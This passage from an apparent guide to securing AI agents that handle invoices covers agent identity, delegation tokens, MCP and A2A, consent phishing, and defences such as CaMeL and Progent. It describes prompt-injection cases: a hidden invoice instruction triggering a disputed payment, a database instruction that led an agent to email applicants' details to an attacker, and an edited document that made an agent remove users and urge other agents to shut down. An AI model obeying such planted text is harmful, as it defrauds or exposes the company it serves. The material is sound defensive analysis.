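The invoice agents also deal with programs that other companies run. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (Kong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the two best-known protocols for this. In November 2024, Anthropic proposed the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which lets agents use outside tools and data. Google followed in April 2025 with Agent-to-Agent (A2A), which lets agents pass work to each other.

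MCP uses OAuth as its main way of authorising agents. Its June 2025 specification requires a tool's server to reject tokens meant for other services and forbids it from passing on the tokens it receives. If services accepted each other's tokens, a dishonest outside firm that provided a currency converter for a company's invoice agent could present the agent's token to the company's payment service. But the specification makes authorisation optional, so the company has to check whether each tool uses it. A valid token also doesn't ensure that the tool's answers are correct.

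In A2A, each agent publishes a card with its name, its address, what it can do and how to log in to it. Anyone can publish a card in the name of the packaging supplier's billing agent. Since version 0.3 (July 2025), the publisher can sign the card, so a reader can confirm that the holder of a particular key issued it and that nobody has changed it since. The signature helps only if the company already knows from another source which key belongs to the supplier. A supplier can also sign a card that exaggerates its agent's abilities.

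Kong and colleagues attacked systems built on both protocols and report causing severe damage with little effort. Their experiments date from 2025, before some of the protections described here were common.

### Should an agent borrow its user's identity?

The easiest way to give an agent access is to let it log in as the clerk it works for. Every system she uses already recognizes her account, including old ones that weren't designed for agents. The agent can't do anything that she couldn't do, so her payment limit also applies to it. NIST acknowledges the appeal of this approach, especially for agents that run on a person's own computer.

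But the agent can also do everything else the clerk can, which might include reading her salary reviews. If the agent misbehaves, the company can't lock it out without locking her out too. Finance departments also need to be able to prove who carried out a transaction, and a shared login makes that hard.

An agent with its own identity has its own entry in the logs and only the permissions its job needs, and the company can shut it off separately. It can also work at night, when no clerk has logged in. But somebody has to manage 200 more accounts, and an agent may have more authority than the person using it. An employee who isn't allowed to order payments could get a payment made by asking an agent that is. The log would then name the agent, which the company can't hold responsible.

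The token in the invoice example avoids most of this by naming both the clerk and the agent. The payment service can then require each of them to have permission, so that neither gains authority from the other. The OAuth standard for token exchange calls naming both *delegation*, and calls borrowing the user's identity *impersonation* because the service can't tell the agent from the user.

Delegation seems the better choice whenever a person has asked for something, but it fits less well when nobody has. If a company saves a clerk's token overnight so that an agent can have payments ready by morning, that long-lived token has most of the faults of a shared password. Giving the agent its own identity would be safer for that job, with narrow permissions and a record of the manager who granted them.

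### Where the standards stand

The basic tools for verifying identity and authority are ready to use. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, has finished OAuth 2.0, token exchange, DPoP and Rich Authorization Requests, the last of which defines the detailed permissions in the table. SPIFFE is also in use. Work designed for agents is less advanced.

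On 17 February 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched a programme to support industry-led standards and open protocols for agents, and to fund research into agent security and identity (*Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*). According to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), any guidelines will be voluntary.

The draft by Booth and colleagues, from the same month, proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could work for agents, and asked for comments. It received over 600 formal responses, according to the conference programme for Galluzzo's 10 November talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), which calls the project "planned". *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the web page of NCCoE, the NIST centre that would run the project, still calls it "potential".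 (The page now uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", instead of "AI".) The centre has published a summary of the comments but not yet a draft project description, so a company that has to secure its agents this year shouldn't wait for NIST's guide.

Even the finished guide may not cover what the invoice company most needs, because Booth and colleagues limit the first phase to agents inside an organisation. They leave out agents from untrusted outside sources, and a supplier's agent would be one of these.

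The IETF is working on several additions to OAuth and SPIFFE, two of which NIST describes as emerging. WIMSE covers how programs identify themselves across different systems, and the Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant would let a company's login system confirm a user's identity to another application, so the user wouldn't have to approve access separately. The OpenID Foundation maintains OpenID Connect, the login standard that could carry the clerk's statement in step 1. It also has a specification called AuthZEN, which gives services a common way to check with a central program whether an action is allowed. The company could then write its rule about phone calls once and use it for both the payment service and the supplier database.

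The most relevant proposal for verifying outside parties may be the verifiable Legal Entity Identifier, from the foundation that oversees identifiers for companies. According to Biometric Update, an agent would carry proof of which legal entity it acts for and the limits of its authority, through a chain of signatures leading back to a verified person at that entity. A supplier's agent could then prove that it works for the supplier. Suppliers would first have to adopt the system, though, and many currently send invoices by email.

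### When the right agent makes the wrong request

Norm Hardy described the original confused deputy in 1988. A computing company let its customers run a compiler that had permission to write to its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. When a customer asked the compiler to save some output under the billing file's name, the operating system allowed it because the compiler had permission to write there, and the compiler overwrote the bills.

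The operating system correctly identified the compiler and its permissions, but it could not tell that the compiler was acting for a customer who had no right to touch that file. This happened without any impersonation. A token that names both the agent and the person it acts for deals with this version of the problem, because the service can check the customer's rights as well as the compiler's.

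Tokens don't prevent attacks that hide instructions in a document the agent reads. Suppose a clerk starts the morning's invoice run, and a genuine supplier's invoice contains a hidden line telling the agent to pay another of that supplier's invoices, which the company is disputing. The agent requests a token for the disputed invoice. The clerk did log in, the agent is the registered program, and the amount matches a purchase order, so every field is correct and the company pays. The token identifies the person whose authority the agent is using, but not the person whose words led to the request. Narrow permissions can reduce the damage, as can software that tracks where text came from.

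### When a person approves a malicious agent

An attacker can also get genuine credentials by asking a user to grant access. In consent phishing, the user receives a link to a real approval page, where the attacker's application requests access to the company's data. If the user clicks "accept", the login system issues the application a valid token, so the attacker doesn't need the user's password.

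In November 2026, Proofpoint described a form of consent phishing aimed at Entra Agent ID and called it BluePhishing. IlSoftware.it's *BluePhishing, il phishing cambia bersaglio* describes the research as a proof of concept, not the discovery of a campaign, although the title of Fadilpašić (2026), *New 'BluePhishing' scam sees criminals spoof AI agents to get access*, suggests that criminals are already using the technique. Compass Security had already published an account of consent phishing with agents in June.

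According to Compass Security, the attacker creates a blueprint in their own tenant, lists the permissions they want and allows the blueprint's agents to inherit them. They then send an approval link to an administrator at the target company. If the administrator accepts, Microsoft's system creates a local representative of the blueprint in the company's tenant, with the right to create agents. The attacker logs in as that representative, using the credential they have held all along, and creates an agent, which inherits the permissions the administrator approved.

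The administrator may have trouble seeing what the new agent can do. IlSoftware.it reports that, in Proofpoint's tests, some inherited permissions appeared only in the tokens that agents received when they ran, not in Microsoft's administration portal or through its programming interface. Compass Security found that working out an agent's real permissions means combining what the blueprint allows with what the company approved. When the blueprint is in the attacker's tenant, the company presumably can't inspect what it allows.

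Real campaigns have used the older kind of consent phishing. The Hacker News' *The New Phishing Click* (2026) discusses EvilTokens, an attack whose tokens survived password resets and could last for weeks or months. Multi-factor authentication didn't help, because the victims had already completed it. A company could end the access only by revoking the approval or having a policy that forced users to approve again.

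Checking a link carefully may not protect the user. Datadog Security Labs' *CoPhish* (2025) showed that pages made with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, look harmless but can have a login button that sends the user to any site the attacker chooses.

Proofpoint recommends limiting users' ability to approve agents from unverified outside publishers. The invoice company could go further and stop clerks from approving any new agent, but BluePhishing can also target the administrators who would approve agents instead. Those administrators should approve only agents that the company set out to install, after confirming the blueprint's identifier with the publisher through a contact they already had. Like the phone call to the supplier, this check is easy to skip when people are busy.

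### When the first requester disappears

Delegated authority is harder to verify when one agent passes work to another. Suppose an assistant in the purchasing department, who is not authorized to order payments, asks a purchasing agent to "sort out" an overdue invoice. The purchasing agent asks an invoice agent to pay it, and the invoice agent requests a token in its own name. The payment service accepts the request because the invoice agent is authorized to prepare payments. The assistant has now ordered a payment, and no record of it names them.

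If each agent instead exchanges the token it received for a new one, the assistant stays in the `sub` field and the payment service can refuse. The limits should also carry over. If a clerk may pay 10,000 and allows one agent 5,000, and that agent passes the job to another whose own limit is 8,000, the most that the last agent should be able to pay is

$$\min(10{,}000,\ 5{,}000,\ 8{,}000) = 5{,}000$$

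The token-exchange standard can record the whole chain by nesting earlier agents inside the `act` field. But under the standard, services are meant to base their decisions only on the subject and the latest agent, and to treat the earlier agents as information. A company that wants to refuse requests passed through an outside agent would need to add that rule itself. The record also depends on every agent in the chain asking for the right kind of token, and the standard doesn't require authorisation servers to reduce permissions at each step. NIST mentions Transaction Tokens, another specification in development, as an attempt to carry the original authorisation along such chains and narrow it at later steps.

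Even a complete chain may be hard to use between companies. The invoice company can check that a supplier's agent holds a valid signature from the supplier, but it can't look up whether the employee who sent the agent was allowed to change the supplier's bank account, or whether she still works there. Biometric Update quotes Dock Labs, which builds such systems, as saying that the receiving organisation has to evaluate where an authorisation came from, what it covers and whether anyone has revoked it.

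Chains also break inside a company, whenever an agent passes on a request as text. In the example of the false director, a note in the supplier's record attributed the new account to her. An agent that reads the note a week later has no token to check. The database should store the authorising token's number alongside each change, in a field that agents can't edit. The payment service could then look for that number before paying, and in this example it would find none.

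## Limiting the damage when a false identity is accepted

If an invoice agent accepts the false director's email as genuine, the possible damage depends on what the software around the model lets the agent do. A company can fix the agent's permissions for each task, restrict what text from outsiders can influence, and hold back irreversible steps until someone has confirmed them another way. Researchers have studied such defences less than the attacks. In the 85 papers on agent security that Hossain and colleagues reviewed, work on attacks outnumbered work on defences by 3.9 to 1.

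### Permissions for each task

A token already limits which service an agent can use and how much it can pay. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that applies finer limits to every tool call. Each of the program's rules allows or forbids one tool and can set conditions on the inputs, such as a permitted recipient. If no rule allows a call, the program blocks it. The program doesn't use a language model to make this decision, so persuasive text can't change it.

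The right rules differ from task to task, so Progent has a language model write them from the user's request before the agent reads any outside content. The model may propose new rules as the agent learns more. An SMT solver, a program that solves logic problems, then checks whether the new rules would allow any call that the old ones didn't. If so, they need approval; otherwise they take effect at once. An attacker who fools the rule-writing model can therefore trigger a request for wider permissions, but someone still has to approve it.

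On AgentDojo, the simulated workplaces that Edelman and colleagues also used, Progent cut the success rate of attacks from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent. On another benchmark, ASB, it cut the rate from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent. Both tests used GPT-4o, an old model, and approved every request for wider permissions, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the rules and the requests, none of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of tools the task needed.

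These tests assume the user's request is honest. If an impostor writes in the owner's chat channel, Progent will write rules to suit the impostor's task. The company can guard against this by setting fixed rules that Progent applies first and that task-specific rules can't override.

A rule also has to check the real target of an action. Leong tested a similar checker on file deletions, and it stopped all 83 attempts to delete something outside the permitted folder. In 34 of them, the path looked acceptable but led elsewhere through a symbolic link, a kind of shortcut. Rules for the invoice agents therefore need to use supplier numbers, because two suppliers can have nearly the same name.

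How much these permissions help against the false email depends on the agent's task. If a clerk has asked the agent to prepare payments, the rules don't allow changes to supplier records, so its attempt to enter the new account number fails. If she has asked it to handle suppliers' requests for changes, it needs the tool for changing those records. A rule can restrict the agent to one supplier's record, but it can't establish whether the new account number is right, because the email is supposed to supply that number, and so the false number is entered. The company should therefore give the two jobs to different agents. A genuine request that arrives during the payment run then has to wait for the other agent, but the delay is small.

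### Rules about where data came from

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, stops text from an untrusted source from choosing the agent's actions. It uses two language models and an interpreter, a conventional program that runs code. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, and *CaMeLoT* (2026) describe how it works:

1. The planning model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools. It never sees the mail, the invoices or any other tool output.
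2. It writes a short program, in a restricted form of Python, that sets out which tools to call and in what order.
3. The interpreter runs the program. Whenever a step requires reading outside text, the interpreter passes the text to a second, quarantined model, which can return a value such as an amount but can't call tools.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it. Anything computed from that value keeps the labels.
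5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against the company's rule for that tool.

For a payment run, the planning model might write something like this:

```
for mail in read_supplier_mail():
    inv = quarantined_model("Find supplier, invoice number and amount", mail)
    account = supplier_record(inv.supplier).account
    prepare_payment(account, inv.number, inv.amount)
```

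The false email can't add a line to this program. If it fools the quarantined model, it puts a wrong value in `inv`, but the account number doesn't come from `inv`. The supplier number does, so an email can still influence which supplier the company pays. The rule for `prepare_payment` should require the supplier, invoice number and amount to match an open purchase order. That check would also stop the credit note that both agents mistook for an invoice.

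If the clerk asks for changes of bank details, the program must call a tool that writes a new account number taken from an email. The company can forbid that tool from accepting any account number that arrived by email, but this blocks every honest supplier that has changed banks as well as the attacker.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, measured how much legitimate work such rules can prevent by running CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with its data rules on and off. With the rules on, every attack failed, but CaMeL completed only 18 of 48 benign runs (37.5 per cent) on each of the two models tested, about half as many as with the rules off.

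Much of CaMeL's protection doesn't depend on those rules. Garby and colleagues sorted 144 combinations of task and attack, and in 97 of them the attack needed a tool call that a legitimate plan would never contain. The rules matter for the other 47, where the plan already includes the call the attacker needs, as a plan for changing bank details does.

Planning in advance can also fail if the request is too open. One task told the agent to read a file and follow the file's instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a program with a branch for every tool, so the file's contents could trigger any of them, and two attacks succeeded with the rules off. If a clerk tells an agent to do whatever the supplier asks, the planning model may write a similar program.

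### Improvements on CaMeL

Garby and colleagues built Randori, an agent that recovers much of the lost work. Its plan can endorse a value, meaning treat it as trusted despite its origin. The planning model writes every endorsement before the agent reads any outside text, so an email can't add one. Randori completed roughly twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its rules on, and only two of 1,296 attacked runs went wrong.

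Randori's labelling is also backed by a machine-checked proof, which CaMeL lacks. Garby and colleagues found a gap in CaMeL's labelling. If a secret determines whether a program changes a variable, CaMeL marks the variable as secret only when the change happens, even though an unchanged variable can reveal just as much about the secret.

The proof doesn't show that an endorsement was wise. In both of the successful attacks on Randori, the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its payment instructions, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with another payment request. According to Garby and colleagues, three other systems that track the origin of data have had the same kind of problem, where the attack changes the content the user asked the agent to use. An invoice specifies whom to pay, so the company shouldn't let a plan endorse an account number merely because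 it appears on an invoice.

CaMeL can also fail when several agents work together, even if each one uses it. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a coordinating agent to get a summary of job applicants from a database and have a third agent send it to a colleague. An attacker had hidden an instruction in the database. The first two agents handled the instruction as data, but the coordinator then included the summary in its request to the third. That agent's planning model treated the whole request as a trusted instruction and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to the attacker. The same could happen in the invoice company whenever one agent's request to another quotes a supplier's email.

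One defence, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately, and its interpreter blocks tool results from entering the instructions. Across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL on each agent separately, and never with multi-CaMeL. These attacks came from a fixed benchmark, and none succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without a defence, so an attacker who adapted to the system might do better.

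Other work tries to make blocked plans less disruptive. CaMeLoT checks a plan before it runs, so it could reject a bad one before the first payment instead of halfway through the batch. *APPA* (2026) lets a blocked task recover through steps that the company has registered in advance. It completed between 64.2 and 91 per cent of tasks, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 defended runs. Its corresponding author has an address at a company, Archestra, so an independent test would be welcome.

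### Delays and confirmation through a second channel

To confirm that the packaging supplier has really changed banks, the clerk needs a second channel that the sender of the email doesn't control, such as the phone call to the number on file, because permissions and labels can't establish this. During the call, the clerk asks the supplier to read out the new account number. A clerk who replies to the email or calls a number in it is only asking the attacker, which is the mistake Doug and Mira made.

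The clerk's record of the call, which agents can't edit, should include the supplier number and the full account number. The supplier database then accepts only that account number for that supplier, and only once. If the record said only "bank change confirmed", an agent could enter a different account number afterwards.

Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, found both weaknesses in a system that required approval for an agent's commands. The first version checked a description of the approved action, so the agent could swap in a different file after approval and run it. A later version tied the approval to the file's exact contents but did not reliably stop the agent from reusing it, blocking only 77.8 per cent of attempts. When each approval worked only once, the system blocked every attempt.

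A delay helps if the phone call fails to expose the fraud, perhaps because the attacker has also taken over the supplier's phone line. The company could hold the first payment to a new account for two working days and notify the supplier through every contact it had on file before the change. The false director wanted the change made before the afternoon's payments, but the hold would stop the money from going out that day even if the clerk had believed the email. An honest supplier that changed accounts would also be paid two working days late, even if its invoice was urgent.

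The false email now fails unless the attacker can deceive the clerk on the phone and keep the real supplier from noticing for two days. A false invoice for an account already on file may still get through, because it doesn't change the bank details and so doesn't prompt a call. Staff have to catch that kind of invoice by checking it against the purchase order.

Confirmation is practical only if the company reserves it for a few actions. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, propose letting agents read non-sensitive data freely, asking for light confirmation of internal changes that involve untrusted data, and requiring multi-factor approval for steps such as wire transfers. They warn that people who see too many requests approve them without reading. Even a careful clerk may make mistakes, so approval shouldn't replace the other limits.

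### Is a restricted agent still worth having?

A finance manager might reasonably ask why she should pay for an agent that can do so little by itself. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent on the median AgentDojo task, according to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). More elaborate planning costs more. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) compares systems that track the origin of data, and on banking tasks the simplest used about 1,000 input tokens, FIDES about 7,700 and PRUDENTIA about 22,600. (The software could reuse most of these from earlier requests, which makes them cheaper.)

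A more serious drawback is that agents complete fewer tasks. On a benchmark of professional tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that applying CaMeL to each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points on the two strongest. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point on the strongest two. Better models evidently cope better with planning in advance. But these tests left out CaMeL's rules about data, which had halved the completion rate in Garby and colleagues' experiment, so full protection may reduce completion further.

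Rules on actions also have drawbacks. Jing's system reduced the success rate of attacks from 98.3 to 7.7 per cent but refused 11.1 per cent of legitimate tasks. Progent kept completion rates close to those of an undefended agent, and only 6 per cent of its rule changes needed approval. But if each invoice led to one change, 1,000 invoices an hour would mean 60 approval requests an hour. The company would do better to write fixed rules for its routine work.

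The objection is weaker for invoices than these averages suggest, because the job is repetitive. One reviewed plan can serve thousands of invoices, and the company needs the agent mainly to read untidy documents, which a quarantined model can do. Suppose 20 of the day's 8,000 invoices come with a request for new bank details, and each phone call takes ten minutes. The clerk spends three hours and 20 minutes on calls, and the other 7,980 invoices aren't delayed. The objection is stronger for open-ended work. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that the loss from rules about data grows as tasks require more tool calls.

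### False instructions in memory

A limit on today's payment run does not protect against a false note that the agent will read next week. The software that Shapira and colleagues used makes such notes easy to create. Before shortening a long conversation, the software prompts the agent to save whatever seems important, which could include an impostor's claim.

In one of their cases, a non-owner persuaded an agent to help write a "constitution" for its Discord server. The constitution was in an online document that the non-owner could edit, and the agent kept a link to it in its memory. The non-owner later added instructions disguised as holidays, and the agent followed them by removing people from the server and trying to get other agents to shut down. Inspecting the memory file would not have revealed the new instructions, because only the linked document had changed.

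The company should store an approved copy of any such document, together with a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the text. The harness loads the approved copy and asks the owner before accepting a new version. The company should also keep the standing instructions in files the agent can read but not edit.

For ordinary notes, the harness can record where each one came from:

| Field | Example |
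|---|---|
| Text | "Packaging supplier has a new bank account" |
| Written by | invoice-agent-017 |
| Based on | Email 88214, outside sender |
| Approved by | Nobody |
| Expires | In seven days |

The harness has to fill in every field except the text, because an agent that believed the email might name the director as the source. The harness can then sign the entry so that later changes can be detected. Leong tested a program that checks signatures before the model sees a record. The program rejected all 750 records that were forged, altered, reused or unsigned. This shows that the code worked as designed, but a determined attacker might still find a way around it. In another test by Leong, removing unsigned content from longer conversations reduced the rate of deletions from 45.2 to 2.5 per cent.

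A signature doesn't make a note true, because if the agent copies a claim from the false email, the harness will sign the copy as the agent's own work. Leong found a similar limit with tokens. In 31 of 42 trials, a party with a valid token still brought about deletions within its permitted scope. This is why the "based on" field matters. *SPA* (2026) extends rules about the origin of data to agents that keep working across many requests, and combines the labels of everything the planning model has processed. On that principle, a note an agent writes after reading outside mail stays untrusted, however official it sounds, and can't justify a change of bank details.

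Expiry dates limit how long an undetected false note can do harm. Claims that give someone more authority should expire quickly, but warnings can stay until the owner removes them, because a warning that someone has impersonated the director is most useful if it lasts longer than the impostor keeps trying.

The harness should also save a dated copy of the memory every day, somewhere the agent can't write. To recover, the owner restores the last copy from before the false message and adds back later notes that don't depend on that message. Without a record of each note's sources, she can't tell which notes to keep and may have to discard all the later ones.

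### After the company discovers an impostor

When the company discovers that an agent has obeyed the false director, it should act in roughly this order:

1. **Hold the money.** Stop every payment to an account that has changed since the false message, and ask the bank to recall any that have gone out.
2. **Revoke access.** Cancel the agent's tokens, its unused approvals and any permission to obtain new tokens. A five-minute token will soon expire, but a harness that can still request another makes this no protection.
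3. **Stop scheduled jobs.** By default, the software that Shapira and colleagues used wakes an agent every 30 minutes to work through a checklist, and it can run other jobs in separate sessions. Closing the impostor's conversation stops neither.
4. **Save the evidence, then restore memory.** Copy the logs and the current memory first, because they show what the impostor changed. Then restore the clean copy and check the standing instructions and the list of scheduled jobs.
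5. **Review every action since the first false message.** The impostor may have made several harmless requests before the one that somebody noticed.

The review can be large. If the message arrived at ten on Monday and the company noticed at ten on Wednesday, one agent would have taken 480 actions over 16 working hours, and all 200 agents would have taken 96,000. Labels on the data let the reviewer start with the actions that used something from the message. She should also compare the agent's log with the bank's records and the supplier database, because logs can have gaps. Jing's log silently lost 9.66 per cent of records when two processes wrote to it at once, and 31.32 per cent when eight did.

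Before the agent returns to work, the tester repeats her earlier tests on a copy with the restored memory. She adds the message that fooled the agent and reworded versions of it.

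## Building checks that fail separately

After the clean-up, the company still has the checker that approved the payment to the false director's account, and that checker would approve the same payment again. Before buying a better one, the company should ask what the new checker would share with the agent. If they share a model, documents, saved notes or a login, an error that enters through any of these can reach both the agent and the checker.

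The options run roughly from least to most separate:

| Second check | What it shares with the agent | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| The same model, asked again | The model and the documents | One more model call per invoice |
| Another model from the same company | The documents, and probably much of the training | One more model call |
| Another company's model | The documents, and some training data | A second supplier, which also sees the mail |
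| A model given different evidence | Perhaps the model | Access to a second source, and its upkeep |
| A fixed rule or lookup | Any facts that the agent supplies to it | Writing the rules, and some blocked honest work |
| A person with independent access to the facts | Only the contact details on file | Minutes of staff time, and a delay |

### Asking another model

The simplest check is to have a model review its own work. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested whether it helps to do this in a fresh session, where the model can't see its earlier conversation. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed 30 pieces of its own work, such as code and tutorials, each with five planted errors. Reviews were graded by F1, a score that combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that are real. The model scored 28.6 per cent in a fresh session and 27.1 per cent in the original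 one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 models on nine sets of problems, from arithmetic to general knowledge. It scored each checker by its gain, the share of correct answers among those the checker accepts minus the share among all answers. Suppose an agent handles 950 of 1,000 invoices correctly and the checker accepts 930 of those. If the checker also accepts 20 of the 50 mishandled ones, 97.9 per cent of the accepted invoices are correct, compared with 95 per cent of all invoices, a gain of 2.9 points. If it accepts 45 of the mishandled ones, the gain is only 0.4 points.

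Checking helped least when a model checked itself, more when it checked others in its family, and most when it checked models from other families. More accurate models were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their relatives. Lu and colleagues suspect this is partly because newer models already check themselves while they work, so a second check may add little. Signs of this self-checking appeared in 96 per cent of answers from Qwen3 models but only 1 to 2 per cent of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The models were fairly small, so the ordering is more useful than the size of any gain.

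A relative of the agent's model is therefore a somewhat better checker than the model itself, but it may be too lenient. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' answers without an answer key. One of them, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71 per cent of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But the Llama model was more accurate, scoring 51 per cent on a multiple-choice version of the questions, against 41 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B. All nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after adjusting for accuracy, and the similar models didn't have to come from the same developer.

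This is hard to reconcile with Kohli, where pairs of judges from the same company were only slightly more correlated than other pairs. The tasks may explain the difference. Kohli's judges each answered a question from scratch, while those in the other two studies had to accept or reject a finished answer, and a model may find an answer more convincing if it would have reached that answer the same way. If so, a company should have its checker read the invoice before seeing the agent's version.

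Song also provides the best direct evidence on using another company's model as a reviewer. Two fresh reviews by Claude found 42.7 per cent of the planted errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7 per cent. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the improvement may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. Of the errors that either Claude or GPT-5.4 found, both found 41.2 per cent, compared with 52.2 per cent for separate sessions of the same model, which is some evidence that using a different model also helped.

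I would not put much weight on the exact figures.

Song wrote the study alone, and the same-model reviews survive only as transcribed summaries. Song discarded one run of self-reviews after an audit, because 92 per cent of that run's findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the files. Even the mixed pair missed 43 per cent of the errors.

A weak outside model is probably not worth paying for as the only checker. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cheapest reviewer in Song's experiment, did no better than Claude reviewing itself. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test of how well models check difficult mathematics, also found that Claude Sonnet 4, a relatively weak checker, couldn't identify the errors in stronger models' work. Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at spotting errors in its own answers, but GPT-5 also did worst on those answers, which suggests that the errors were harder to see rather than that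 Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured its own work.

### Reweighting a panel or changing its members

Kohli tried several ways to make the panel of nine judges more independent without replacing any of the models. Reversing the order of the possible answers and raising the temperature (which makes a model's choice of words more random) made as little difference as rewording the question. Step-by-step reasoning raised the correlation and lowered the majority's accuracy from 72.0 to 69.2 per cent.

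Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven companies lowered the number of effective votes from 2.18 to 1.93. Less than half of that drop came from having two fewer judges. The rest occurred because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items.

Better ways of combining the votes didn't help much either. Kohli estimated that equally accurate but independent judges would have reached 94.0 per cent accuracy by majority vote, 22 points above the actual result. Giving more accurate judges more weight added 0.2 points. Across four sets of questions, the stable methods closed at most 11 per cent of the gap, even with weights set using the answer key. A method that weighted judges by their correlations closed 20.6 per cent of the gap on one set but did worse than a simple majority on another.

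All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 sentence pairs, so no weighting of their votes could have produced the right answer there. To correct the other pairs that the majority got wrong, the weights would have had to favour whichever minority was right.

Li and colleagues had more success by changing the members. They started with the five or seven most accurate of their 32 models and searched for a better panel by replacing at most two. In all eight cases, the new panel was 24.8 to 56.0 per cent more diverse and 0.10 to 1.10 percentage points more accurate. One search replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.8-max with Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, which ranked 30th and last for accuracy. Diversity rose from 2.5 to 3.9, and the majority's accuracy rose from 86.9 to 87.1 per cent.

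The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because they mostly tested different changes. Kohli mostly kept the same judges and changed how they answered or how their votes counted, while Li and colleagues removed strong models that duplicated each other. Kohli's attempt to select judges failed because it picked the strongest model from each company, as Li's results would predict. Selecting by company also helped little in Li's study, where allowing only one model per provider raised the median diversity of nine-judge panels by at most 0.11.

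Li's percentages also describe how varied the judges' departures from human opinion are, not how many effective votes a panel has. Even the full panel of 32 had only about two effective votes. If effective votes rose by the same 56 per cent, which is a generous assumption, a panel of five with Kohli's average correlation would go from 1.95 to about 3.0. That would be a real improvement, but the company would still be paying for five judges to get about three effective votes.

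Li and colleagues scored the panels on the same items they had used to choose them, which inflates the scores. A company that selects a checker from several candidates should hold back some planted bad payments and use them only for the final measurement.

Weak models improved these panels, although a weak reviewer was useless to Song. A weak judge in a panel of five affects the verdict only when the others are divided, while a lone checker has to find every error itself.

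### Different evidence, rules and people

The same model can be a useful second check if it has something new to look at. *VeriHarness* (2026), which describes a system for checking long tasks, attributes the benefit of same-model checking to several such additions. The checker can look up a source or do a calculation that the first attempt left out. It can compare several attempts and investigate where they disagree. It can also work through a list of checks that people wrote after earlier failures, and that list may cover something every attempt missed.

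For the credit note, a second copy of the agent could read the purchase order and the record of returned goods instead of the supplier's document. It would find a return and no unpaid order without having to notice the minus sign. The check depends on the company keeping accurate records that don't come from the agent's own reading of the mail.

A conventional program can do part of this job more cheaply by matching payments to open purchase orders. Its rules give the same result every time and share no training with the agent. The program can also catch a misread digit in an international bank account number (IBAN), because two of the characters are check digits that it can recalculate from the rest, but an attacker's real IBAN will also pass this check.

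A fixed rule also depends on the facts it receives. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) points out that if an agent supplies false context, the rule will return a false verdict as reliably as it would otherwise return a true one. The decisive facts must therefore come from a component other than the agent, as the clerk's record of her phone call does, or the rule engine must collect them itself.

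A human reviewer adds little by looking at the same screen as the agent, as the clerk did when she approved the payment to the attacker. A reviewer can help more by telephoning someone who knows the right account number. None of the model studies above measured how many frauds such a call stops, so the only reason given here for making it is that the information comes from a separate source.

### Nobody approves their own request

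Accountants have long used separation of duties, a rule that the person who requests a sensitive action can't also approve it. For example, a clerk who adds a supplier can't approve the first payment to it. Stealing then requires either two dishonest people or one who can deceive the other, and a second person has a chance to catch honest mistakes.

Software can enforce this rule strictly. In the "governed" mode of *ContextNest* (2026), a system for managing the documents that agents rely on, nobody can approve a version they wrote, not even a senior reviewer. The check is in the programming interface that changes a document's status, so skipping the approval screen doesn't bypass it. *L3M* (2026), a system for running agents, lets an agent pass permissions to agents below it but never grant any to itself. It can also split a job so that one agent builds a program and another runs it, with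 an approval that specifies the exact bytes to run.

These rules compare identities. If `invoice-agent-017` requests a change of bank details and `invoice-agent-018` approves it, the names differ and the rule is satisfied. Yet the two agents could fail together in several ways:

- They may run on the same model. *Governed AI-Agent Coordination for Dementia Care* (2026) separates six roles, including a planner and a monitor of outcomes, but allows all of them to be modules around one foundation model.
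- They may share a memory. If the first agent saves a note that the director has confirmed the new account, the second may read the note as independent confirmation.
- They may read the same misleading document, in which case even two very different models could accept it.
- One may simply pass the other's request along. A human can't approve her own request, but an industry analysis that Jing quotes warns that agents can, "by routing through each other."

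Formal separation still has some value. The dementia-care design uses a fixed rule engine to check consent and approval, so a faulty planner can't silently give itself permission, whichever model it runs on. But limiting what each agent may do doesn't provide a second opinion, so a company that needs both has to arrange them separately.

### A test of separated duties

Jing built and measured a system of this kind in September 2026. It controls an agent that can run commands on a computer, and it divides the work among four roles:

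1. The planner, which is the agent's side, drafts an action.
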